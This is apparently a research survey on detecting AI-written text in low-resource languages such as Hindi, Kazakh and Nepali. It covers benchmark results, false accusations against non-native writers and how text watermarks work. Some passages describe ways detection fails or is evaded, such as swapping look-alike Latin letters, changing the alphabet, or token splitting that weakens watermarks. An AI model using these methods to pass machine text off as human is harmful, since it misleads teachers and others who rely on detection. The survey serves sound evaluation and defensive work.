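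| Binoculars | Telugu | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 60.7 |
| Binoculars | Hindi | 73.3 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 27.4 |
| Binoculars | Tamil | 86.4 | 86.5 | 83.3 | 62.3 |

On familiar kinds of text, Qwen scored higher than XLM-R-large in all three languages. On a new kind of text, Qwen did only slightly better than guessing, while XLM-R-large's score hardly changed. A school that chose between them using the usual test, which covers only familiar text, would pick Qwen, even though it did worse on the new kind.

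XLM-R-large and Binoculars failed in different ways on the altered Hindi texts. XLM-R-large still separated machine texts from human ones almost perfectly when ranking them by score, with an AUC of 0.994. But its macro-F1 was only 61.3, probably because the alterations shifted the scores and the threshold chosen on clean text no longer fitted. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.357, which is worse than guessing. A new threshold would not fix this, because Binoculars usually gave the altered machine texts more human-like scores than the real human texts.

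Hindi has more digital text than Telugu or Tamil, yet Binoculars did worst in Hindi under every condition. The amount of text in a language is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular detector will work in it. Devalla and colleagues collected the human-written texts for each language from different websites and books, which may also have affected the results.

Trained detectors beat Binoculars by a wide margin on Hindi text similar to their training data, as they did in DetectRL-X, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. DetectRL-X covers English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, French, Russian, Portuguese and German, none of which uses a Brahmic script such as Devanagari, Telugu, Tamil or Sinhala.

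For IndicDetect, Devalla and colleagues discarded texts with more than 5% of their tokens outside the language's own script, which removes most text that mixes Hindi with English or spells Hindi in Latin letters. People often write this way in chat messages and on social media, so the scores are weak evidence of how well detection works on such messages and posts.

### A million Hindi texts

*TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) describes SHAKTI, a much larger dataset for Hindi alone. It has 83,900 human texts, 503,400 machine texts and 419,500 altered machine texts. The machine texts come from eight language models, including Sarvam-1, which its developers built for Indian languages. The dataset covers essays, news, Wikipedia articles and answers to questions.

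The dataset's size doesn't make up for a serious imbalance in length between its human and machine texts. The human texts average 29 words and barely more than one sentence, while the averages for the eight models run from 115 to 773 words. A program that only counted words could probably tell many of the human and machine texts apart. Agrahari and colleagues set a minimum of about 1,000 characters for the machine texts, while the human texts average 171. The minimum can't have applied everywhere, because five of the models average less than 1,000 characters.

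The same paper introduces a detector, TRIDENT, that uses machine translation. It translates a Hindi text into another language, such as English, and back into Hindi, then measures how much the text has changed:

S′ = F(F(S; Hindi → English); English → Hindi)

TRIDENT uses a translation model F to translate a text S into another language and back, producing S′. It then compares S and S′ with an encoder and can also compare their wording directly. The idea is that a language model tends to rewrite text in its own style. Machine text already has that style, so it should change little, while human text should change more. The simplest version labels a text as machine-written if the similarity between S and S′ is above a fixed threshold.

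Agrahari and colleagues report that TRIDENT beat the other detectors they tested on Hindi datasets and also worked in Urdu, Arabic, Russian, Chinese, English and Korean, though the results depended on the translation model. The length imbalance in SHAKTI weakens its evidence, because changing one word alters a 29-word sentence more than a 700-word article. Short human texts may therefore seem to change more simply because they are short.

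People also found it hard to judge who had written these texts. Four native Hindi speakers, two of them specialists in Hindi linguistics, labelled 800 samples. Their agreement on whether a text was human or machine-written was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Asking a fluent reader to check a detector's result is therefore a weak safeguard.

The three benchmarks differ in the variety of their texts and in how far their tests go beyond the training data:

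| Study | Languages | Generators | Kinds of text | Are test texts from the same sources as training texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | 78 | 19 | News articles, social media posts | Yes, for human or machine |
| Devalla and colleagues | Hindi, Telugu, Tamil | 3 | Academic, news, creative, film reviews | In some tests; others use a new domain |
| Agrahari and colleagues | Hindi | 8 | Essays, news, Wikipedia, answers to questions | In some tests; others use a new domain |

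Other datasets for the region are narrower. Agrahari and colleagues describe an earlier Hindi collection, AG_hi, whose 7,043 human articles come from just two news outlets, BBC Hindi and NDTV. They also list an Urdu dataset, HLU, with 1,014 texts. It covers several domains, but they don't list it as including altered texts or output from more than one generator.

### Who wrote a translated text?

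Whether a machine-translated text counts as "AI-written" depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a Nepali aid worker writes a report in Nepali and machine-translates it into English. An employer who wants to know whether the worker did the work should not count the report as AI-written, because the worker chose the facts and the argument. But a researcher collecting examples of natural English should leave it out, since a machine chose every English word.

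A detector with only two labels has to call this report human-written or machine-written. In an earlier test that Macko and Kopal describe, detectors wrongly flagged human texts more often after machine translation, which suggests that "machine-written" is the more likely label. TRIDENT might make the same mistake, because if a language model produced the English version, the text would already have a machine's style and might change little in another round of translation.

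The finer version of BLUFF's authorship task has four labels:

- *Human*: a person wrote the text.
- *Machine*: a model wrote the text or completely rewrote an existing one.
- *Mixed*: a model made light or moderate changes to a human text.
- *Machine-translated*: a model translated the text from another language.

In BLUFF, the aid worker's English report would count as machine-translated. If the worker had asked a chatbot to polish the Nepali draft, the result would count as mixed. The mixed category includes only human writing edited by a machine, but many people edit a machine's draft instead.

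Detectors transferred much less well on this task. mDeBERTa's score fell from 76.4 in high-resource languages to 59.9 in low-resource ones, and mBERT's fell from 80.6 to 57.2. Guessing would score about 25. The best transfer score in low-resource languages was 62.1, from XLM-R-large. Joint training again closed the gap, with mDeBERTa reaching 77.5 in low-resource languages and LaBSE 82.0. Lucas and colleagues found that detectors mostly confused mixed texts with machine texts, which is unsurprising because they differ in degree.

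With transfer, mDeBERTa scored 43.8 in Nepali, 41.6 in Sinhala and 61.2 in Amharic. These scores are as doubtful as the other single-language scores, but they are consistent with the averages, which show that a detector without training data in the language is often wrong about how a text was produced.

Even a correct label may not tell the employer whether a person or a model wrote the original text. BLUFF labels a text as machine-translated in either case. When a model invented a news story in English and translated it into Nepali, the Nepali version got the same label as a machine translation of a journalist's article. To find out who wrote the original, the employer would need evidence from outside the text, such as the Nepali draft and its editing history.

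Translation also affects what BLUFF measures. Much of its machine text in low-resource languages began in English, and the model then translated it. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay in Sinhala gets text written in Sinhala from the start. The two kinds of text may differ, so a detector that recognises one could miss the other.

### When "human" texts aren't human

Researchers usually infer that a text is human-written from its source, such as a newspaper, an encyclopedia or a journal. This inference is weaker in languages where publishers fill part of their websites with machine translations, because a translated page can look like ordinary journalism.

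Wrong labels distort a test in two ways. Suppose 150 of 1,000 Sinhala texts labelled "human" are unnoticed machine translations. A perfect detector of machine-produced text would flag those 150, so its measured false-positive rate would be 15% even though it had made no mistakes. A detector trained on the same texts learns to treat signs of machine translation as signs of human writing. It may then score well on more texts from the same websites while labelling machine translations as human.

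Devalla and colleagues used only Tamil texts published before 2022. This excludes text from ChatGPT and later chatbots, but not machine translation, which publishers were using long before then. Their Telugu texts came from contemporary websites, including articles found through Google News, so they could contain both chatbot text and machine translation.

The essay collection that Agrahari and colleagues used also contained English essays with Hindi translations, which they excluded to avoid translated text. Their Wikipedia texts may still include translations, because they came from a complete copy of Hindi Wikipedia, where volunteers can add translated articles.

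Texts from known writers are safer to treat as human-written. SHAKTI's essays came from an online competition for students aged 18 to 20, so the organisers at least knew who had submitted each one. But there were only 126 essays, all on a travel-related topic.

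## False accusations and missed texts in Kazakh

In October 2026, Ozaman published a test of AI-text detectors on Kazakh. Public detectors built for English flagged many human-written texts as machine-written. Zero-shot detectors with carefully set thresholds rarely made this mistake, but they missed at least half of the machine text. Fine-tuned detectors did much better, though they failed on short texts, text in a new alphabet and text from models built for Kazakh. Results in Nepali or Amharic could be worse, because CC-100, the text collection used to train the common multilingual encoders, has twice as much Kazakh as Nepali and seven times as much Kazakh as Amharic.

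### How the test worked

The benchmark has 3,811 human-written passages from Wikipedia, news sites, general web pages, and student essays and reports published online. Ozaman used only text collected before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly all the passages are 120 to 320 words long.

Nine AI systems produced another 5,597 passages. Eight language models wrote 3,363 of them, either from a topic or by continuing the first 50 words of a human passage. The other 2,234, which are harder to classify, include human openings with machine-written continuations, human texts that a model polished, and machine translations from Russian. The ninth system, NLLB-200, only translated.

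Two of the eight models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 adapted to Kazakh. Ozaman kept texts from these and from two of Google's Gemma 4 models out of the main training data to test how well detectors work on unfamiliar models.

The test covered three kinds of detector:

- Five public detectors from Hugging Face, all trained on English. A school without a Kazakh tool could download them today.
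- Zero-shot detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, with scoring models from four families.
- Two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, fine-tuned on Kazakh passages from the benchmark.

The table shows all five public detectors, three of the zero-shot combinations and both encoders. "Calibrated" means the threshold was set to flag 1% of human Kazakh passages that were not in the test. The last column covers machine text from the four models whose output the encoders were trained on.

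| Detector | Threshold | AUC | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Machine passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR RoBERTa | Default | 0.292 | 81.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| Desklib DeBERTa | Default | 0.537 | 59.3% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot RoBERTa | Default | 0.621 | 25.5% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | Default | 0.650 | 11.8% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| HC3 RoBERTa | Default | 0.499 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
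| Binoculars with Gemma 4 | Calibrated | 0.931 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 50.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Llama 3.2 | Calibrated | 0.814 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 16.5% |
| Binoculars with Qwen3 | Calibrated | 0.509 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | Default | 0.998 | 9.9% | 21.1% | 99.9% |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | Default | 0.998 | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% |

### What each kind of detector got wrong

TMR RoBERTa flagged four out of five human passages as machine-written, and it usually gave human texts higher scores than machine texts. Desklib's detector flagged 79.6% of the student essays and reports. HC3 had no false positives because it flagged nothing, so a false-positive rate means little without a detection rate.

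Changing the public detectors' thresholds didn't help. When Ozaman set the thresholds to flag 1% of human Kazakh passages, no detector caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written ones, compared with the 1% that random flagging would catch.

The zero-shot detectors flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human passages, close to their target. The best detector, Binoculars with a small Gemma 4 model, missed half of the machine text. Ozaman tried 44 combinations of formula and scoring model, and no other caught more than 23.7%. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT performed at chance with Qwen3-4B. With the Llama and mGPT models, they ranked texts better than chance but caught little of the machine text at a strict threshold.

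A detector that ranks texts better doesn't always catch more AI text at such a threshold. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.849 when it used a version of mGPT with extra Kazakh training as its scorer, but its detection rate stayed at about 10%.

The fine-tuned encoders, by contrast, caught nearly all the machine passages but wrongly flagged some human ones. Although they ranked texts almost perfectly, their default threshold was too low for human writing they hadn't seen. mDeBERTa flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of 50-word excerpts, probably in part because its training data let it use text length as a shortcut.

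### Why most flags can fall on honest writers

To judge how likely a flagged essay is to be machine-written, a teacher needs to know the *base rate*, the share of all the essays that are machine-written, as well as the detector's false-positive rate.

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written. Fakespot flagged 25.5% of human passages and, across all eight models, about 35.7% of machine passages. At those rates, it would flag:

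- 950 × 0.255 ≈ 242 honest essays
- 50 × 0.357 ≈ 18 machine-written essays

That makes 260 flags, and 242 of them, or 93%, fall on honest writers. In general, if p is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

If 5% of essays are machine-written, an essay flagged by Fakespot has a 7% chance of being machine-written, so the flag gives the teacher almost no information. TMR does worse, with 97% of its flags falling on honest writers. If half of all the essays were machine-written, 42% of Fakespot's flags would still be wrong.

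A lower false-positive rate makes a much smaller share of flags wrong. AINA-KK-Det, the detector that Ozaman eventually built, flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught about 84% of machine passages. From the same 1,000 essays, it would flag about 9 human-written ones and 42 machine-written ones, so roughly one flag in six would be wrong. But the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.4% to 2.7%, and at 2.7% more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

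The risk to an honest student also grows with each submission. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who submits ten essays has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that, in applications from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submitted several essays.

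### Kazakh-built models and the Latin alphabet

With a calibrated threshold, mDeBERTa caught at least 96.8% of the passages from each of the six global models, including two whose text was not in its training data. It caught only 47.1% of KazLLM's passages and 62.7% of Sherkala's.

It isn't clear why. One possible reason is that the training data included text from Gemini models, which are closely related to the two unfamiliar global models, both Gemma 4, but nothing from relatives of KazLLM or Sherkala. The Kazakh-built models are also small, and Ozaman ran them with a setting that discourages repetition. Their text may be closer to human Kazakh, but not because they copied it, since only about 1% of their six-word sequences appeared in the human passage the prompt was based on.

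The strict threshold explains part of the failure. At the default threshold, mDeBERTa caught about 85% of the passages from both models, so many of their texts scored above the default threshold but below the strict one. The exact rates at the strict threshold are also very uncertain, because they are based on 85 KazLLM passages and 75 Sherkala passages. With the uncertainty in the threshold included, the interval for KazLLM runs from 4.7% to 80.0%.

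Detectors failed more completely when the script changed. People in Kazakhstan write Kazakh in Cyrillic, but the country is officially moving to a Latin-based alphabet. Ozaman used a program to convert human and machine passages into the 2021 version of that alphabet. mDeBERTa's AUC fell to 0.384, and at its calibrated threshold it caught none of the converted machine text. Of the 20 detectors in this test, 17 caught at most 0.5%. The other three caught more only by also flagging 15% to 85% of the converted human texts.

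The detectors were probably trained on little or no Kazakh in this alphabet. Nepali in Latin letters might cause similar errors, although people have typed it that way for years and training data may include more of it.

About 5% of the human-written passages had Latin letters inside Cyrillic words, most often a Latin "i" in place of the identical-looking Kazakh letter, so a detector can't treat mixed letters as proof of cheating. But mixed letters can also hide machine-written text. When Ozaman replaced a tenth of the eligible letters in machine-written passages, mDeBERTa's detection rate fell from 99.0% to 63.3%.

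### Repairs and their costs

Ozaman then tried to repair mDeBERTa without collecting new data. Each row of the table adds one repair to those above it. "Familiar models" are the four models whose texts were in the training data.

| Repair | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Caught: familiar models | Caught: 50-word machine excerpts | Caught: KazLLM | Caught: Latin script |
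|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default threshold) | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 85.9% | – |
| Calibrated threshold | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Conversion to Cyrillic | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 99.0% |
| Training on both scripts | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 95.7% | 48.2% | 99.7% |
| Training on matched lengths | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 94.2% | 48.2% | 99.7% |
| Separate thresholds by length | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 67.3% | 45.9% | 99.2% |
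| Binoculars as a second detector | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 41.1% | 57.6% | 85.2% |

**Calibration on local writing** brought the largest gain, cutting false flags from 76 to 8 per 1,000 human passages. It barely reduced detection on familiar models but reduced it greatly on short texts and on KazLLM. It required only 391 human passages on topics absent from the training data. A sample that small gives a rough threshold, because 1% of 391 is about four passages. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate could actually produce a rate between 0.4% and 2.6%. Calibration also needs a detector that can rank AI texts above human ones in the language, which is why it worked here and failed with the public detectors.

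Converting Latin-script text to Cyrillic before scoring restored detection from zero to 99.0%, with no measured increase in false flags. The test was easy, however, because another program had converted the text to Latin script by fixed rules, which the converter only had to reverse. People spell less consistently, and the test didn't include informal Latin spellings or the alphabets proposed in 2017 and 2018.

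Once script conversion was in place, training on both scripts did little to improve detection in Latin script. It helped the detector catch short machine texts but raised the share of short human texts falsely flagged from 1.0% to 5.6%. Matching the lengths of human and machine texts in training lowered that share to 3.6%. Separate thresholds for short texts lowered it to 1.3%, but the detector again missed a third of short machine texts.

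With Binoculars added as a second detector, detection of text from the Kazakh-built models rose by 12 points for KazLLM and 4 points for Sherkala, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The combination flags a text if either detector's score crosses its threshold. To keep false flags at 1%, both thresholds had to be stricter, and detection of familiar models fell from 98.7% to 85.2%.

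Training on text from KazLLM and Sherkala was an unreliable remedy. On its own, it raised detection to 76.5% and 80.0%, but at the default threshold the same detector flagged 82.2% of 50-word human excerpts, probably because Sherkala's texts are especially short. When Ozaman combined this training with the script and length repairs, detection of familiar models dropped to 64.8%.

AINA-KK-Det, in the last row of the table, isn't clearly the best choice. With only calibration and conversion to Cyrillic, mDeBERTa flagged about as many human passages as AINA-KK-Det did and caught 98.8% of text from familiar models. A university that mostly expects text from global chatbots might reasonably use that simpler version.

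Anyone who repeats this work should also train the detector several times, because single runs varied widely at a strict threshold. When trained on both scripts, the detector caught 32.4% of text from familiar models in one run and 99.7% in another. Every fine-tuned result above is therefore an average of three training runs.

### Limits of the Kazakh study

The human passages are the weakest part of the benchmark. Ozaman, a native speaker and the only annotator, checked a random sample of 52 after the dataset was final and judged only 33 valid. Twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation. Among the student essays and reports, 6 of 13 were valid.

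Some apparent false positives may therefore be correct flags on machine-translated pages. This possibility can't explain the public detectors' failure, because TMR flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages and Fakespot flagged 9, shares close to their rates on the full test. But it makes the figures for student writing uncertain. The calibration passages included no student essays either, so a school should collect essays from its own students before relying on the 1% target.

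Ozaman also chose the final version of AINA-KK-Det after seeing test results, which tends to inflate those results. On the separate calibration passages, the detector flagged 1.5% of human passages and 2.3% of 50-word excerpts, and caught 89.0% of text from familiar models. Each group of topics in this check was judged with thresholds set on the other groups. These figures are safer to rely on, though they come from a small sample.

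The study didn't test any commercial detectors, including the one from the vendor whose product Kazakh universities use. That vendor advertises false positives "reduced to 1%", but the study doesn't show whether the claim is true. The machine texts came from small or openly available models rather than the main versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that most students use.

### Non-native writers of English

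Many speakers of low-resource languages also study and publish in English. Detectors have much more training data in English, but they may mistake the writing of non-native speakers for machine text.

Some students in Nepal have sued their universities after AI detectors gave inconsistent results, according to The Kathmandu Post's *AI detection woes drive students to court. Universities search for answers* (2026). In November 2026, Nepal's Supreme Court refused to register a petition from law students who objected to universities making their own AI rules, the Nepali-language news site Online Khabar reported. In India, Chief Justice Surya Kant said that nobody should find a student guilty of misconduct based on a detector's output alone, according to Yadav's *AI detectors incorrectly flag essays of non-native English speakers*.

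The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays, but they wrongly flagged an average of 61.22% of the TOEFL essays, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89.

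Liang and colleagues blamed perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a language model to predict. Learners have a smaller vocabulary, so a model can predict their next word more easily, and predictable text looks machine-written to detectors. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the team had ChatGPT make the word choice more native-like, and more of the American essays after the team had it simplify them.

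#### The Czech replication

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech with newer detectors. They compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 by native schoolchildren, and 29 by advanced learners with 29 by native teenagers. None of the three kinds of detector they tested was consistently more likely to mistake the learners' essays for AI text.

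In Czech, learners' essays had higher perplexity than native speakers' essays, meaning they were less predictable, which is the opposite of the pattern in English. A limited vocabulary makes a text easier to predict, but grammar and spelling errors make it harder. Al Ali and colleagues think errors have a larger effect in Czech than in English because Czech has many word endings to get wrong.

The researchers' own detector seemed biased against learners, labelling 52.4% of their essays correctly, compared with 71.6% of the native schoolchildren's. The gap arose because many of the native essays contained a special space character that the detector treated as a sign of human writing. Replacing it with an ordinary space lowered the figure for native essays to 42.4%, below the learners' score.

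They also ran their commercial detector, Plagramme, on the English essays from 2023:

| Writers | Language | Essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Czech | 2.0% |
| Native schoolchildren | Czech | 1.0% |
| Advanced learners | Czech | 0.0% |
| Native teenagers | Czech | 3.5% |
| Chinese students (TOEFL) | English | 23.1% |
| American eighth-graders | English | 0.0% |

The Czech result therefore doesn't refute the English one. The detector that showed no bias against learners of Czech still flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. This is a large improvement on 61%, but still a serious bias if it holds for other essays.

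#### Larger tests in English

The 2023 dataset has only 179 essays from two very different sources, so it can't show whether the bias is general. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. After accounting for differences in length and perplexity, they found that most detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, but the effect was usually small.

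More accurate detectors tended to be less biased. A version of the detector DeTeCtive showed the largest gap between learners and other students, and it was no better than guessing at recognising machine text. Desklib's detector was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.994, and gave the two groups almost identical average scores, but it wrongly flagged 59.3% of human passages in Kazakh. For this detector at least, the language of the text mattered far more than whether the writer was a native speaker.

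Stowe and colleagues also report that seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because there were 9,443 non-White learners and 1,221 White ones, and a gap of the same size is less likely to be statistically significant in the smaller group.

#### Editing and AI polishing

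Hiring an editor doesn't reliably protect a writer from false flags. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers with versions edited by native speakers. For documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

Before editing, the 13 detectors wrongly flagged from 0% to 100% of these documents. The extremes are weak evidence for or against bias, because Park and colleagues used one uncalibrated threshold for every detector and had no comparison group of native writers.

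Polishing a text with AI raises the risk that a detector will flag it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on English research abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15. After a language model rewrote those abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64.4% and GPTZero 37.6%.

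Whether it is an error to flag text polished or translated with AI depends on the rules, since a model produced some of the words. Non-native writers have more reason than native writers to use AI for these tasks, so a detector could flag them more often even if it had no bias against unaided non-native writing.

#### What could reconcile the results

Differences in language, detector quality and text length could explain the studies' results. After the 2023 study, the detection company Turnitin said that its own tool was harsher on non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is the company's claim about its own product, but it fits the Kazakh results, in which several detectors falsely flagged short human texts most often.

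The writing task could also matter. The 2023 comparison was between exam essays and ordinary school essays, so the exam setting may partly explain the detectors' results. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, offers indirect evidence from Russian. When the same language model wrote on the same topic under different instructions, the scores from all four detection methods changed, three in one direction and one in the other. Those texts were machine-written, so the effect on human writing could differ.

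Researchers also disagree about the role of perplexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors, much like zero-shot detectors, mostly measure how typical a text is, which would explain a bias against writers who use common words. But Al Ali and colleagues found almost no link between Plagramme's scores and the predictability of the English essays, so something else must have caused its false flags on the TOEFL essays.

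Researchers could separate these explanations by giving native and non-native writers the same task, time and word limit, in English and in a second language. They would then need to run current commercial detectors on the essays, with thresholds calibrated on similar writing. The writers should also come from more countries. The 2023 essays came from Chinese students and the larger set from American schools, so neither gives a false-positive rate for Nepali or Amharic speakers writing in English.

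## Watermarks in text generated in different languages

Watermarks can work well outside English. In a test of eleven well-resourced languages, four of six designs caught more than 90% of the marked text from base models, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection fell sharply with instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chatbots. The test didn't include Nepali, Sinhala or Amharic.

Watermark detection avoids one cause of the false accusations against Kazakh writers and non-native writers of English. The detector looks for a pattern that software created with a secret key, so a plain style or small vocabulary shouldn't make a text look suspicious. But the software can create the pattern only where the model has several suitable tokens to choose from, and languages may differ in how often that happens.

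### The green list

In the green-list design, which Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, the software takes four steps before each token:

1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share of the vocabulary, γ, is typically 0.5.
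3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of choosing a green token over a red one by e², or about 7.4. The green and red lists change with the preceding tokens, so no word is green throughout the text.

To check a text, a detector needs the key and the tokenizer but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count lies above chance:

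z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. An unmarked text has γT green tokens on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. A threshold of z = 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of about 1% if the tokens' colours are independent.

That condition can fail because a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. Every language has common phrases, so unmarked text can score too high with an unlucky key. Fernandez and colleagues therefore counted each repeated sequence only once and tried 50 keys to find ones that behaved as the theory predicts. The problem could be worse in a script that the tokenizer splits into bytes, because the same short byte sequences recur very often.

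### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini, chooses each token with a knockout tournament instead of a bonus. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. For a tournament of m rounds, the software draws 2ᵐ candidates using the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. The key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every token in each round. The software pairs the candidates, keeps the one with the higher value from each pair, and settles ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

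Here are invented values for a tournament of two rounds:

| Token | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| big | 0 | 0 |
| large | 1 | 1 |
| huge | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the software draws "big", "large", "big" and "huge". In the first pair, "large" beats "big". In the second pair, "big" and "huge" tie, and "big" advances by chance. "Large" then wins the final, so the model writes "large".

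The detector recalculates these values for each token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, while marked text scores higher because winning tokens tend to have more 1s. As with the green list, the detector doesn't need the model.

The tournament leaves every token's probability unchanged on average over all possible keys. Researchers call such a watermark *non-distortionary*. The green list is distortionary because it raises the probability of green tokens above what the model assigned.

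### Why a watermark needs free choices

Neither method can mark a token that the model is bound to write. If every candidate in a tournament is the same token, that token wins whatever its values are. With a green list, the bonus makes little difference when one option is far more probable than the rest. The table shows the effect for a model with two options, a bonus of 2 and an even chance that each option is green:

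| Probabilities of the two options | Average share of green tokens |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 69% |
| 90% and 10% | 61% |
| 99% and 1% | 52% |

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this effect in *TextSeal*. It applies to Gumbel-max, a watermark that uses the key in place of the random numbers that normally decide between tokens. An unmarked text of T tokens has an expected score of T, and a marked one has an expected score of at least

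T + (π²/6 − 1) × H ≈ T + 0.64H

H is the total *entropy* of the model's choices, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options and zero when it has only one. The guaranteed signal gets stronger as H increases.

A watermark can become very weak when a model has little choice about what to write, as with computer code. Fernandez and colleagues had language models rewrite short programs with a Gumbel-max watermark. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the detector caught 3% of the working programs from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and none from one with 70 billion. The larger model's output was more predictable, so the watermark had less influence on which words it chose. The programs were also short, which gave the detector less evidence.

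### How extra tokens could hide a watermark

Tokenizers often cut words in low-resource languages into more pieces. The effect on a watermark depends on whether the model could plausibly generate alternatives to the extra pieces.

In an invented example with γ = 0.5, an English text has 130 tokens, 65% of them green. The same content in another language takes 400 tokens. Of these, 300 are word endings that the grammar nearly determines, and half of them are green by chance. The other 100 are free choices, and 65% of them are green, as in English.

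| Tokens counted | Number | Green | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 130 | 84.5 | 65 | 3.4 |
| Other language, all tokens | 400 | 215 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Other language, free tokens only | 100 | 65 | 50 | 3.0 |

At a threshold of 2.33, the detector would catch the English text and miss the other one. The forced endings halve the z-score because they add random variation to the count but no signal. A detector that could identify and ignore the endings would catch both texts.

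This example only illustrates a possible mechanism. If the model had chosen all 400 tokens freely and 65% had been green, z would have been 6.0, and the extra tokens would have made the watermark easier to detect. Only tests can show which effect is larger in a real language.

### Six watermarks in eleven languages

In August 2026, Nemecek and colleagues published an audit of six watermarks in English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. All eleven languages are in classes 4 and 5, the two best-resourced classes in the scheme by Joshi and colleagues. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how watermarks perform in lower-resource languages such as Nepali, Sinhala or Amharic.

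Three of the watermarks use green lists. KGW is the standard design described above, Unigram keeps the same green list throughout a text, and XSIR gives words with similar meanings in different languages the same colour. The other three, SynthID-Text, DIP and EXPEdit, aim to preserve the model's probabilities on average.

Nemecek and colleagues used Mistral-NeMo-12B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, each as a *base model*, which continues a text, and as an *instruction-tuned model*, which has had further training to follow requests. For every combination, they generated 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts of up to 200 tokens from the same prompts.

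The table gives average detection rates across the eleven languages, with one shared threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest rate among the three models.

| Watermark | Caught, base models | Caught, tuned models | AUC, tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 96.5–99.2% | 38.9–68.9% | 0.900–0.966 |
| Unigram | 0.0–89.8% | 3.7–54.6% | 0.851–0.943 |
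| XSIR | 21.5–78.4% | 4.3–26.6% | 0.775–0.864 |
| DIP | 93.1–97.5% | 19.6–51.3% | 0.823–0.924 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.7–100.0% | 60.2–94.1% | 0.946–0.993 |
| EXPEdit | 99.1–100.0% | 22.5–57.7% | 0.621–0.918 |

With base models, four of the watermarks worked well in every language. The detection rate for texts marked with SynthID-Text never fell below 99%, and the lowest rate for any of the four was 79.8%, for DIP in Turkish.

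With tuned models, average detection fell below 70% in 16 of the 18 combinations of watermark and model. The exceptions were SynthID-Text with Mistral and with Qwen. These results matter more in practice because most people use tuned models.

The tuning may not be the only cause, because the prompts changed too. The base models continued translations of the same sentences in every language, while the tuned models answered prompts that native speakers had written. The audit can't separate the effect of the tuning from that of the prompts.

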